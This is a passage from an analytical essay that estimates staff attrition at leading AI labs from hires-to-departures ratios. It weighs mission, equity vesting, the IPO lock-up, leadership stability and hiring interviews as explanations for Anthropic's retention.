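Zeki's main measure is the hires-to-departures ratio, the number of people who joined in a period divided by the number who left. It was 22 at Anthropic in 2025, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. At Google DeepMind it fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

Zeki Data (2025), which advertises its dataset as the most accurate ever created on people in advanced technology, followed 20,900 people at ten companies. It included research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers and similar staff, and left out managers, interns, sales staff and other non-technical workers. Nolan cautions that the analysis may have missed some people because it relied on public information.

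The ratio of hires to departures depends on both how fast a lab is growing and how often its people leave. For example, two labs might each start a year with 100 people and lose 10 per cent of their average headcount. If one grows to 250, it averages 175 people and loses 17.5. It has to hire 150 people to grow and 17.5 to replace those who left, so its ratio is 167.5 divided by 17.5, or about 9.6. If the other grows to 110, it averages 105 people, loses 10.5 and hires 20.5, so its ratio is about 2. Both labs have the same attrition rate, but a journalist could report that the first is nearly five times better at retaining staff.

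In general,

ratio = 1 + *g* / [*a* × (1 + *g*/2)],

where *g* is growth over the year and *a* is attrition, both as fractions. If we know the ratio and the growth, we can work out the attrition. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff have grown by 152 per cent a year since 2022, and OpenAI's by 97 per cent. With 152 per cent growth and a ratio of 22, Anthropic would lose about seven people for every 100 it had at the start of the year. Its average headcount would be 176, so attrition would be about 4 per cent. The same calculation gives 14 per cent for OpenAI.

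| Lab | Hires per departure | Average yearly growth since 2022 | Implied attrition | Growth at which attrition would equal Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 22 | 152% | 4% | – |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 5.7 | 97% | 14% | 21% |
| Meta, 2025 | 3 | no figure | – | 9% |
| Google DeepMind, summer 2026 | 2 | 27% | 24% | 4% |

These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years, while the ratios are for 2025 or a single quarter. This mismatch has little effect on the estimate for Anthropic. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's whole workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, or roughly 169 per cent a year. At that rate, attrition would be 4.4 per cent, compared with 3.2 per cent if growth were 100 per cent and 4.8 per cent if it were 200 per cent.

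The attrition estimate for OpenAI depends more on the company's growth. It would be 8.5 per cent if OpenAI's technical staff grew by half in 2025, and 18 per cent if they grew by 150 per cent. It would match Anthropic's 4 per cent if they grew by only 21 per cent, which seems very unlikely because they had been nearly doubling every year.

For comparison, SignalFire reports attrition of about 9 per cent among engineers at 12 large technology companies. If Zeki's data are right, Anthropic's technical staff leave at about half that rate and OpenAI's leave at a rate above 9 per cent.

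### A young workforce

Rapid growth also lowers attrition itself, because more of a lab's staff are new. New employees have usually finished looking for a job and may have to wait before any of their shares vest. At the growth rate Zeki gives for Anthropic, at least 60 per cent of the technical staff at the end of a year would have joined during that year.

In an extreme case, nobody leaves in the calendar year they join, and 15 per cent of those already there leave every year. Two labs that each start the year with 100 people would then both lose 15. If one grows to 250, its average headcount is 175 and its attrition is 8.6 per cent. If the other grows to 110, its average is 105 and its attrition is 14.3 per cent. The faster-growing lab would appear better at keeping its staff only because it hired more people.

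This bias also makes OpenAI's retention look better, though by less. We can remove it by assuming that everyone who left in 2025 was already there at the start of the year. Anthropic would then have lost about 7 per cent of its established technical staff and OpenAI about 21 per cent. The ratio between the two rates is a little smaller than before, but OpenAI's is still nearly three times as high.

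A ratio as high as 22 can also change a lot if Zeki misses a few departures. Anthropic began 2025 with about 940 staff. If 7 per cent left, that would be fewer than 70 people, and fewer still among the technical staff Zeki tracks. If Zeki had found 40 departures and missed ten, the true ratio would be below 18, but the attrition estimate would rise only from 4 to about 5 per cent. Attrition rates are better for comparing labs with very few departures, because the ratio exaggerates small differences between them.

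The fall in DeepMind's ratio from 12 to 2 also calls for caution. The ratio was 12 in the second quarter of 2023, when Google merged its Brain team into DeepMind. If Zeki counted the people who moved across as hires, 12 is much too high. Zeki also compiled its data in August 2026, partway through the third quarter and during a summer when several of DeepMind's best-known researchers resigned.

### Two ratios for the same lab

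SignalFire publishes its own hires-to-departures ratio for engineers. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war*, which summarises a press report from the summer of 2025, gives ratios of 2.68 for Anthropic, 2.18 for OpenAI, 2.07 for Meta and 1.17 for Google. The figures cover one year, according to Semafor. Zeki's 2025 ratio for Anthropic is eight times SignalFire's.

The ratio of 2.68 hires per departure and SignalFire's own retention figure cannot both describe the same people leaving in the ordinary sense. At that ratio, growth of 152 per cent would require Anthropic to lose about 90 engineers a year for every 100 it started with, or 51 per cent of its average engineering headcount. The retention figure implies attrition of 11 per cent. With attrition that low, the ratio would mean that the engineering team had grown by only about 21 per cent in a year, although the company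 as a whole had more than tripled in 2024 and was still growing fast.

The periods differ by about six months, but that can't explain an eightfold difference. A looser reading of the measure explains little of it either. SignalFire defines the measure as engineers hired for each one who leaves, but also says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are growing their engineering teams two to three times faster than they are losing people. Even if 2.68 meant net growth divided by departures, there would be 3.68 hires per departure, still far below 22.

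Job titles are a more likely explanation. SignalFire counted people with standard engineering titles, such as software engineer or data engineer, and excluded ambiguous ones. Zeki also counted research scientists and "members of technical staff", a title AI labs give to both researchers and engineers. SignalFire may therefore have missed many of the people Anthropic hired. If it also treated a change of title as a departure, it would have counted Anthropic software engineers who started calling themselves members of technical staff as having left the company.

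OpenAI uses the same sort of titles, and its SignalFire ratio of 2.18 is just as hard to believe, because at 97 per cent growth it would mean attrition of 55 per cent. The problem therefore seems to be how SignalFire measures AI labs in general. Zeki's ratio is more plausible, since the attrition it implies is at least possible for companies growing this fast.

SignalFire and Zeki both rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third. But Anthropic's ratio is only 1.2 times OpenAI's in SignalFire's data and nearly four times OpenAI's in Zeki's, so the labs can look similar or very different depending on which data a writer uses.

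### How much of the gap survives

The evidence that Anthropic retains staff better than its rivals is strongest in the comparison with OpenAI. SignalFire's retention data imply that OpenAI's recruits left nearly twice as often as Anthropic's, and Zeki's later data imply that its technical staff left about three times as often. SignalFire and Zeki studied different groups of people in different years. Missing data could explain Zeki's entire gap only if Zeki had missed about two of every three people who left Anthropic and none of those who left OpenAI. The flow of engineers between the two labs also favours Anthropic, once corrected for the labs' sizes. Anthropic very likely retains its people better than OpenAI does, but the exact margin is unknown.

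In the retention figures that made Anthropic famous, it led Google DeepMind by only two percentage points. That is a tie in a group of about 85 people, so it's a little odd that the figures became evidence for the power of Anthropic's mission in particular. A gap may have opened since, but the estimate of DeepMind's attrition in the summer of 2026 depends on how fast its technical staff were growing. Attrition would be 24 per cent at DeepMind's average growth rate of 27 per cent, and 9.5 per cent if growth were 10 per cent a year. It would match Anthropic's only if growth had slowed to about 4 per cent. Anthropic probably does better now, but a partial quarter of data is weak evidence of how much better.

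Meta's 64 per cent covers the whole company, so it does not belong in the comparison. Zeki's ratio of 3 is more relevant because it covers only researchers and advanced engineers. If Meta's technical staff grew by more than 9 per cent in 2025, they left at a higher rate than Anthropic's. Growth above 9 per cent is a reasonable guess, since SignalFire described Meta that summer as adding thousands of engineers, but without a growth rate from Zeki the size of the difference is unknown.

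Anthropic's attrition also seems to have fallen. At the 11 per cent annual rate that SignalFire's figure implies, its ratio in 2025 would have been about 9 instead of 22. Part of the drop could come from comparing all recruits with technical staff only, or from the larger share of newcomers. A real drop would be hard to explain by mission alone, because Anthropic's stated purpose hardly changed over those years while the value of its shares rose enormously.

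A new two-year retention figure would be much more informative than the old one. Nearly everyone who worked at Anthropic at the end of 2024, about 940 people, will have passed the two-year mark by the end of December 2026. In a group that size, chance would move an 80 per cent retention rate by less than three points either way.

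## Other reasons to stay, and how to tell them from the mission

Between 2022 and 2025 Anthropic's shares multiplied in value, its products began to sell, and its main rival went through a public crisis. Any of these could have kept people at Anthropic, whatever they thought about AI safety.

### Shares that rise after the offer letter

An employee who leaves loses her unvested shares, so a rising share price makes leaving more expensive. Anthropic was valued at $380bn when it raised money in February 2026 and at $1.5tn, about 3.9 times as much, when it listed that November. In May it raised another $65bn at a valuation of $965bn, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The new shares issued in that round diluted existing shareholders' claim on the company by nearly 7 per cent. After that dilution, a share award from February was worth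 about 3.7 times as much in November.

The table below compares four imaginary engineers who join at different times. Each gets $4m of shares, which vest monthly over four years. The valuations are real, and the calculations exclude dilution.

| Joined | Anthropic's valuation | Whole grant at the listing price | Still unvested in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $61.5bn | $97.6m | $67.1m |
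| February 2026 | $380bn | $15.8m | $12.8m |
| June 2026 | $965bn | $6.2m | $5.6m |
| November 2026 | $1.5tn | $4m | $4m |

A rival would have to replace about $24m a year in shares to hire the engineer who joined in August 2025, and $1m a year to hire the newest recruit. If both engineers valued the mission at $300,000 a year, as the committed people in the hundred-researcher example did, that would noticeably raise the offer needed to hire the newcomer but barely change the one needed to hire her colleague.

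Most of Anthropic's staff are closer to the bottom of the table than the top. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee had worked there about nine months at the time of the listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). That fits the company's growth of 169 per cent a year, a rate at which the workforce doubles in about eight and a half months. On a four-year vesting schedule, half the staff would have more than four-fifths of their first grant still to vest.

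Unvested shares must have given people at OpenAI a reason to stay too, since investors last valued the company at $852bn, according to Fortune (2026). Rising equity can explain the gap between the two labs only if Anthropic's shares rose faster, or if its staff expected them to. By the spring of 2026 that was a reasonable expectation, because private buyers' demand for OpenAI's shares had reportedly weakened. Shares in Google and Meta were very unlikely to quadruple in nine months, which gave an ambitious engineer at either company a good financial reason to leave for Anthropic.

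If people who joined in the autumn of 2026 leave sooner than those who joined in 2025, either equity or mission could explain the difference. The later recruits have smaller equity gains, but the theory of compensating differentials also predicts that later recruits to a growing lab will care less about its mission.

Vesting dates are more useful. The engineer who joined in August 2025 will have received her whole first grant by August 2029. Unless Anthropic has given her more shares by then, that reason to stay will disappear within a month, while her opinion of the mission should barely change.

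### Shares that are hard to sell

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, has suggested that because Anthropic shares were hard to sell, few people left the company to found their own. A founder may go without a salary for a year or more and needs money to live on.

Options can make the problem worse. Private companies commonly give leavers about 90 days to buy the shares their options cover before the options expire. Suppose an engineer has 200,000 vested options at $3 each and the shares are worth $50. She would need $600,000 to buy them, and depending on the type of option, she could owe nearly $4m in tax on a gain of $9.4m. She would not be able to sell any shares to pay the tax, so staying until the company lists would be much easier.

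However, some Anthropic employees had sold shares privately to investors before the listing, and the company planned its tender offer in February 2026, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Someone with $10m of vested shares who sold just a tenth of them would have had $1m before tax, enough to live on while starting a company. If Karpathy is right, more people should have left to become founders after each sale.

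Hard-to-sell shares probably delayed some departures from Anthropic, but they don't explain why OpenAI lost more people. OpenAI's shares were private too, yet its former employees founded both Anthropic and Mira Murati's start-up. Well-known AI researchers can raise money from investors without selling anything they own.

They explain even less well why people refused Meta's offers. Meta could pay in cash and publicly traded shares, which are worth most to someone whose wealth is tied up in a private company.

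### Working for the lab that is winning

Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's revenue reached $16.3bn in the first half of 2026, about 1,300 per cent more than a year earlier. Its valuation passed OpenAI's for the first time that May. A company growing this fast has new senior jobs to fill, and an engineer's work reaches many more customers than it did a year before. The company also looks good on her CV, which makes staying more attractive but also makes it easier to leave.

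Commercial success is hard to separate from the mission, because Anthropic justifies building powerful AI by arguing that safety-minded labs should be among the leaders. An employee who accepts this argument has more reason to stay when the company is ahead. If Anthropic fell far behind, she might conclude that her work there no longer affected how the world develops AI, even if the company's principles had not changed.

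Success explains the 80 per cent retention figure less well, because the people counted in it had joined by early 2023 and stayed at what was then the smaller and poorer lab. It better explains the very low attrition of 2025, and slower growth may now test that explanation. Revenue grew 47 per cent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, after growing 144 per cent the quarter before. But if growth keeps slowing and more people leave, the share price will probably have fallen too, and it will be difficult to tell whether the slower growth or the lower share price mattered more.

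Access to computing power is a strong reason to stay at a leading lab. Researchers test ideas by training and running models, so a person with more chips can try more ideas. Someone who leaves a large lab for a university or a small start-up usually loses most of this capacity. But computing power is a weak reason to prefer Anthropic to Google or Meta, which have enormous data centres. Amazon and Google, which both rent out computing power, own nearly 15 per cent and about 14 per cent of Anthropic, so it has well-equipped backers. However, its headcount has grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024, and its computing power would have had to grow as much to keep each researcher's share the same.

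### Calm at one lab and a crisis at another

All seven of Anthropic's founders are still there, while OpenAI has lost many of its early leaders, including Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within a week, after more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back.

A few departures at the top can lead to many more below, as Murati's did. The SignalFire figures cover this period. Anyone who joined OpenAI between 2022 and early 2023 would have experienced the crisis before completing two years there, so part of OpenAI's low retention may reflect a bad year rather than a lasting difference between the labs.

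Google DeepMind's record supports this explanation. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis led it throughout those years, and its retention was almost the same as Anthropic's, even though it talks much less about the dangers of AI. The two labs with stable leadership kept about four-fifths of their recruits, and the lab in turmoil kept two-thirds. With only three labs this could be a coincidence, but retention tracked stable leadership more closely than the strength of each lab's safety mission.

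Anthropic's stability may be partly due to its mission. Its founders left OpenAI together because they agreed about how to develop AI, and people who agree on that are less likely to fall out later. Some of the people who left OpenAI also resigned on principle. Controlling for upheaval when comparing the labs would therefore also remove part of the mission's effect.

### What contracts prevent

Notice periods and non-compete clauses can keep people in a job they would like to leave. DeepMind reportedly makes some researchers wait before they can join a competitor, which is a serious deterrent in a field that changes every few months. By the end of the wait, a researcher's expertise could be out of date, and a rival that needed her at the start may have hired someone else.

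California law voids almost all non-compete clauses, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta can't use them to keep staff there. Non-competes may raise DeepMind's retention, particularly in London, but they can't explain the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. If DeepMind dropped them, Anthropic's retention lead over it would probably grow.

### Inferring an employer's value from who moves

Economists can measure how much people value an employer without asking them why. In *Ranking Firms Using Revealed Preference*, Sorkin (2018) estimated the value of US employers from workers' moves between them. He starts with two firms of equal size, A and B, that each make the same number of job offers, at random, to the other's staff. If more people accept A's offers than B's, workers must on the whole prefer A. If B also pays more, A must be better in ways other than pay, and B's higher wages compensate workers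 for what it lacks.

Real firms differ in size and in how actively they recruit, so the method has to correct for both. Leaving aside layoffs, the formula is

(moves from B to A) / (moves from A to B) = (offers by A / offers by B) × (staff at B / staff at A) × (value of A / value of B).

If the ratio of A's value to B's is three to one, a worker who can choose between them will pick A three times out of four.

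The earlier correction to SignalFire's 8-to-1 ratio was a rough version of this formula that used the number of people each lab added in place of the number of offers it made. The correction left a factor of five, which is the value ratio. This implies that an engineer with both offers would choose Anthropic five times out of six.

With more than two employers, Sorkin's method uses all the moves at once. A firm's value is the number of people it hires from other firms, each weighted by the value of the firm they came from, divided by the number who leave it. Suppose a lab hires 20 people from a lab with a value of 2 and 40 from a lab with a value of 1, and loses 20. Its value is (20 × 2 + 40 × 1) / 20, which is 4. Each firm's value depends on the others', so a computer has to solve for them together. Google's original method of ranking web pages works similarly, with links in place of workers.

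Sorkin applied this to about half a million employers in 27 US states, using government earnings records from 2000 to 2008. In the working paper, Sorkin (2017) found that earnings fell in 37 per cent of direct moves between employers. Workers went to a higher-paying firm in 57 per cent of direct moves, but to a firm that ranked higher by value in 66 per cent. In the published article, Sorkin concludes that compensating differentials account for more than half of the variation in pay between firms.

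A pay cut alone is weak evidence that someone moved for the mission. Sorkin estimates that better conditions at the new firm explain only about 40 per cent of moves to lower-paying firms. He attributes the rest to layoffs and personal circumstances, such as a job that has become unpleasant. Someone who takes less money to move from OpenAI to Anthropic may have left because of a row with her manager.

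Using the method on AI labs would require a count of the offers each lab makes, including rejected ones. Sorkin did not have this count, so he estimated it from where unemployed people were hired, assuming they get the same mix of offers as everyone else. AI labs hire few unemployed people, so new PhDs would be the nearest substitute. The hiring totals used above are a less reliable substitute. If people accept Anthropic's offers more often than OpenAI's, Anthropic makes fewer offers per hire, and the true value ratio is greater than five.

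Pay would be harder to measure, because an analyst would have to know what each engineer expected her shares to be worth. Valuing the shares at their price on the day of the offer would understate pay at a lab with good prospects, and the method would then count the expected gain as an amenity.

Even with perfect pay data, the method works only when people move towards lower pay. If Anthropic pays more than OpenAI, as The Next Web reported in 2026, and engineers also prefer Anthropic, higher pay might explain all of that preference or only a little of it. Sorkin says he cannot identify amenities that come on top of good pay, and the mission at a well-paid lab is such an amenity. The informative cases are people who had a higher offer from a rival than from Anthropic.

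The model also leaves out counteroffers and lasting differences in taste, and assumes that workers broadly agree on which employers are best. That assumption doesn't suit a safety mission, which some researchers value highly and others think is a mistake. Ranking the labs separately for safety researchers and product engineers would help. If both groups had the same pay and share awards but only the safety researchers strongly preferred Anthropic, the mission would be a likelier reason than money.

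### Meta's offers as a test

In the summer of 2025 Meta made a few Anthropic employees the kind of offer that Sorkin's method requires, because it raised what they could earn elsewhere while Amodei changed nothing at Anthropic in response. According to Burleigh, Amodei argued on the podcast that someone should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Zuckerberg picked them out, as if by throwing a dart at a board. If Amodei had matched the offers, nobody could have told whether people stayed for the money or for something else.

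At least seven OpenAI employees accepted offers from Meta, and Jackson's report from the same summer mentions two Anthropic engineers who had reportedly gone there. But Anthropic was smaller, with about 940 staff at the end of 2024. OpenAI would have had about 1,500 if its whole workforce had doubled as quickly as its technical staff did. If Meta had drawn nine people at random from the two labs, two or fewer would have come from Anthropic about a quarter of the time. Both counts of departures are minimums, and neither lab has disclosed how many of its people Meta approached.

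The refusals are even harder to count. Amodei said that far fewer people had left Anthropic for Meta than had left other companies, but he gave no names or numbers. He also had an interest in the answer, because he was competing with Meta for these people and had just refused to pay them more. Describing the refusals as proof of belief in the mission puts pressure on employees who are still undecided, because leaving would then look like a lack of belief. And the employees who explained their decision to him were talking to their chief executive, so they had reason not to mention their share options.

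Altman similarly said that none of OpenAI's "best people" had accepted Meta's offers. At least seven people had gone, so whether his claim is true depends on who counts as the best. Chief executives whose staff are being poached tend to say such things whether or not they are true, so Amodei's version should carry little weight without the numbers.

Even if he was right that many people refused $100m, some of them could have made as much by staying. Anthropic's valuation rose about 24-fold between August 2025 and the listing. Ignoring dilution, an employee with $4.1m of unvested shares that August would have had $100m if she stayed until they had all vested. A senior researcher could easily have held that much.

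But an employee who expected the shares only to triple would have needed $33m of them to match Meta's money, and far fewer people can have held that much. The most convincing evidence that the mission kept people would therefore come from recent recruits who turned Meta down despite small grants and modest expectations for the share price. There may well have been some. Anthropic knows what each person's grant was worth and probably knows who had an offer, so it could publish a summary without naming anyone.

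Amodei also said that Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission", which he thought could not be bought. He suggested that Meta would end up with less committed people. If he was right, those who moved to Meta should have left unusually quickly. The researcher with the reported $1bn package did, but one departure could have many causes.

### Departures around the listing

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 changed what staff could do with their shares, but not the company's stated mission. Companies that list usually impose a lock-up, a period in which existing shareholders may not sell. Anthropic had considered an unusually long lock-up, and also letting existing holders sell some shares in the offering itself, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. Under the final rules, non-founder employees could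 sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first day, and can sell another 35 per cent after the company reports its 2026 results, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026).

MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts the first-day allowance at 315 million shares, worth $26bn at the offer price of $83. The allowance covered former employees and consultants as well as current staff and directors. An employee who resigns normally keeps her vested shares and waits to sell them, as she would have done anyway. A lock-up therefore gives her little reason to stay, although people often describe it as one. Unvested shares do make leaving expensive, and vesting continued after the listing.

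On the morning of the listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised a question that many investors had. Some prominent people had already left. Anthony Morris, who created the desktop version of the company's programming tool Claude Code, left on 23 October. Thariq Shihipar, one of the tool's main engineers, announced his departure the next day. Cat Wu, its head of product, finished on 30 October and joined OpenAI within days. *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮*, from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, describes all three farewell messages as warm towards Anthropic. Morris called leaving the hardest decision of his career and added that he now had time to play *Grand Theft Auto VI*. Shihipar said he deeply identified with the mission and planned to rest.

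OpenAI confirmed that Wu would lead product management for its core products, according to 凤凰网's *离职消息公布仅一天，Claude Code前负责人Cat Wu宣布加盟OpenAI* (2026). She said she respected OpenAI and mentioned its more than one billion users. She had left Anthropic once before, in July 2025, when she and Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, joined the coding start-up Cursor, but both returned two weeks later. Cherny stayed at Anthropic when she left this time. An X account that tracks staff moves between labs claims that Shihipar is also going to OpenAI, according to 新浪网's *Anthropic刚上市就遭 “失血”！Claude Code核心再传跳槽OpenAI* (2026), but this is unconfirmed.

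Wu's move is hard to reconcile with most explanations of why people stay. She had worked on one of Anthropic's most successful products, and the company was weeks from a listing. If her shares vested over four years from August 2024, without a reset after her return from Cursor, nearly half of her first grant was still unvested. But OpenAI's offer is not public, and it may have replaced everything she lost. Her reference to a billion users suggests that she cared about reach, but someone who believed in OpenAI's mission could give the same reason.

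Three departures in two weeks are not many for a company this size. If 4 per cent of Anthropic's 5,300 employees left each year, the rate estimated for its technical staff in 2025, about eight would leave every two weeks. The three stood out because they were well known and worked on the same product. They left before the listing, so they can't have left because they could already sell shares on the stock market, though knowing they soon could may have made leaving easier.

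By early December, staff had been able to sell for barely two weeks, and a resignation planned in November might not appear in any data until the new year. But the explanations lead to different predictions about the following months.

| What keeps people at Anthropic | What should happen after the listing |
|---|---|
| Hard-to-sell shares | Departures rise soon after each date on which staff may sell, mostly to start-ups or time off |
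| Unvested shares | Departures stay low until the share price falls or large grants finish vesting |
| Commercial success | Departures rise if revenue growth slows or rivals' models pull ahead |
| The mission | Departures respond to the company's conduct, and little to share prices or sale dates |

The lock-up may also help to separate the effect of share value on retention from the effect of the company's success. Four further batches, of between 303 and 353 million shares each, can be sold from dates between 15 December and 2 February, and another 1.7 billion shares after the annual results. MarketWatch argues that so many new sellers could push the price down. Unvested shares would then be worth less, though staff would have learned nothing new about the business or its principles. If resignations rose after such a fall, especially among recent recruits whose grants had lost value, that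 loss would be the obvious cause. But the dates are public, so the price may already reflect them. The shares opened at $111.50 and were below $90 by the end of the second day.

Wealth complicates the prediction that employees committed to the mission will stay. A committed employee with $20m in the bank can afford to leave and start a safety charity, while a less committed one may stay for the next batch of shares. Who leaves and where they go will therefore matter. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company divided between effective altruists, who try to use their money and careers to do as much good as possible, and people hoping to profit from the listing. Separate departure figures for people who joined before and after the company became valuable would allow a rough comparison of the two groups.

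The company is now large enough for a real change in attrition to show quite quickly. Attrition of 4 per cent a year would mean about 53 departures a quarter, and a return to the 11 per cent implied by SignalFire's older figure would mean about 146, a difference too large for chance alone to produce. The first useful quarter will be the one after the annual results, when staff who have waited to sell can sell up to 45 per cent of their stock.

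## How mission language and interviews change who is hired

A lab's departures depend partly on whom it hired. Anthropic presents its mission to applicants at every stage of hiring, and this could shape its workforce in three ways. The mission language could change who applies. Interviewers could pick committed candidates over equally able ones who care less about the mission. Or people with no strong views could come to share the company's outlook after they join.

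Adverts that attract believers, interviews that select them, and changes of mind after joining would each leave Anthropic with staff who talk a lot about the mission, so outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right. Any rival could copy the adverts, but an interview that reliably detects conviction would be much harder to build. If people mostly change their minds after joining, their reasons for applying matter less.

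### From the advert to the interview

Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, sets out seven principles, the last of which is "Put the mission first". It describes the mission as "the final arbiter in our decisions" and warns that AI could pose "unprecedented risks to humanity". Applicants for non-technical jobs should have "a genuine interest in the mission". Further down, the page lists competitive salaries and equity, 22 weeks of paid parental leave, and a match for donated shares, up to a quarter of an employee's grant. It does not suggest that applicants will have to choose between the mission and money.

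Anthropic also tells applicants that about half its technical staff had no previous experience in machine learning. This widens the pool of applicants, and people from other fields may be more likely than AI specialists to need a reason to move.

According to The Undercover Recruiter's *How to Get a Job at Anthropic in 2027* (2026), candidates apply online, speak to a recruiter, take a skills test and talk to the hiring manager. They then have several video interviews, including one about values, before Anthropic checks references and matches them to a team.

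Anthropic's application form asks why the candidate wants to work there. In February 2025, the form told applicants that the company valued the response highly and that great answers were often 200 to 400 words long (Willison, 2025). At the time, Anthropic asked people not to use AI in their applications because it wanted to understand their interest in the company "without mediation through an AI system".

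Anthropic dropped that rule five months later (Burleigh, 2025, *$61.5 billion tech giant Anthropic has made a major hiring U-turn*). Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) says applicants should write a first draft themselves and may then have Claude refine it. They can use AI to prepare for live interviews, but not during them unless Anthropic says so. One of the company's suggested prompts asks Claude what Anthropic values in candidates. The essay was probably never a strong test of conviction, and it is a weaker one now that every applicant can get free help from Claude.

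### The culture interview

Every candidate also has a culture interview. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said the company had held one "since day one", according to Bain Capital Ventures' *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei on How To Maintain Your Startup’s Culture in Hypergrowth* (2024). She advised other founders to write down the qualities they want and assess candidates against them as objectively as possible, because interviewers otherwise tend to favour people like themselves.

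Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article in which former employees said that in the early years even back-office recruits had to pass this interview. A hiring manager texted one unsuccessful candidate that it was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". The remark was presumably a joke, but it suggests that some staff thought the interview tested belief as well as character.

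An employee nominated by colleagues conducts the interview, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Candidates must describe a moral dilemma they have faced and how they handled it. A Bloomberg reporter who spoke to candidates and recruiters found that the questions required more introspection than people expected, and that Anthropic liked candidates who pushed back. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, summarising Bloomberg's feature, adds that the company expects candidates to think critically about Anthropic itself. Failing this round more or less ends an application.

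In the best-known question, which one applicant described to Axios, interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if a safety decision sent the stock to zero. Other applicants remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a full script, so both accounts could be accurate.

People disagree about when the question began. Two former employees told Axios that it had not previously been part of the process, while posts on Blind, an anonymous website where workers discuss their employers, show that candidates were hearing it in 2025. Amodei's "day one" refers to the interview, not this question. The interview is probably as old as the company, and the question was added later, by 2025 at the latest, perhaps after those two employees had left. The question seems to have begun at least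 several months before August 2026, when Fore wrote that Anthropic was "now" asking it, which made it look like a response to the coming stock market listing.

It isn't obvious what a good answer would be. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had said they would not be happy, because they wanted to do good while building a sustainable business. The interviewer did not seem to like this. But somebody devoted to AI safety could be unhappy too, because a worthless Anthropic could not pay for safety research or influence other labs. An interviewer who wanted cheerful acceptance would reward candidates for hiding a reasonable objection. The question could be useful if interviewers care more about how candidates reason, but Anthropic has not published how it scores answers.

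### What rivals tell applicants

OpenAI's recruiting language is close to Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Interview guide* says the company wants people who are "passionate about collaboratively building safe AGI for all of humanity" and that all its employees are dedicated to that mission. OpenAI dropped the word "safe" from the mission statement in its tax filing, but the word is still prominent in what it tells recruits. The guide also recommends that candidates read the OpenAI Charter, a statement of the company's principles. In advice published by OpenAI (2025), its head of recruiting told applicants to be ready to explain why they wanted to work there.

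The difference is in the interviews. OpenAI's guide describes four to six hours of final interviews about the candidate's area of expertise and mentions no separate round on values. Interviewers may still ask about values, since the guide lists alignment with the mission among the things OpenAI looks for.

OpenAI has also described itself to recruits in quite different terms. Its undated *Core values* page includes "Intense and scrappy" and, on scale, "When in doubt, scale it up." The list of values on its careers page, in a copy Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, begins with "Humanity first". A researcher who worries that AI is moving too fast would probably find the second list more attractive.

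Google DeepMind's *Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity* invites people to build breakthrough systems "safely and responsibly", but most of the page is about other attractions, such as malaria research, better weather forecasts, Nobel Prize-winning colleagues, Google's own chips, and products that reach billions of people. It says almost nothing about what could go wrong.

An applicant who wanted only to build safe AI that benefits humanity could therefore choose any of the three labs. If Anthropic's warnings of catastrophe change who applies, they probably do so by attracting people who share that fear and putting off people who think it is exaggerated.

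A company's conduct may attract people more than its mission language does. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic had recruited had joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that he asks these recruits to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. He has said that after about five of these messages, the other company tires of them and soon has a team working on the same practice.

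Having rivals copy Anthropic's practices is useful if the aim is to make the whole industry safer, but each copied practice gives candidates one less reason to prefer Anthropic. The messages are also weak evidence of why people joined, because the new employer suggested the reason and people are unlikely to write that they wanted the shares.

### Experiments with job adverts

No published study measures any of these effects at an AI lab. The best evidence comes from experiments in which economists randomly varied job adverts and recorded who applied.

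For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up their own data-entry company in the United States and ran an experiment with more than 1,100 job seekers. They randomly varied whether they offered $11 or $15 an hour and whether they presented the work as socially useful. The social message increased the number of applicants by 25 per cent, about as much as the 36 per cent higher wage did. The people it attracted were also more productive and made fewer mistakes, though they put a higher value on their free time.

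The message and the higher wage also worked better together than their separate effects would suggest, which is encouraging for a lab that offers both a mission and high pay. But the jobs were short and hourly, and the comparison, as in Burbano's experiments, was with an employer that mentioned no social purpose rather than with a rival that had one.

The other three experiments took place in public service, where employers have long worried that better rewards would attract the wrong people.

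*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) examines a Mexican government programme that was hiring 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest areas. The programme advertised 5,000 pesos a month at a randomly chosen set of its 106 recruitment sites and 3,750 at the others. The higher wage attracted people who had earned more in their previous jobs and did better on intelligence tests. They also scored at least as well on a questionnaire about their motivation to serve the public. The programme was more likely to fill its posts at the higher wage.

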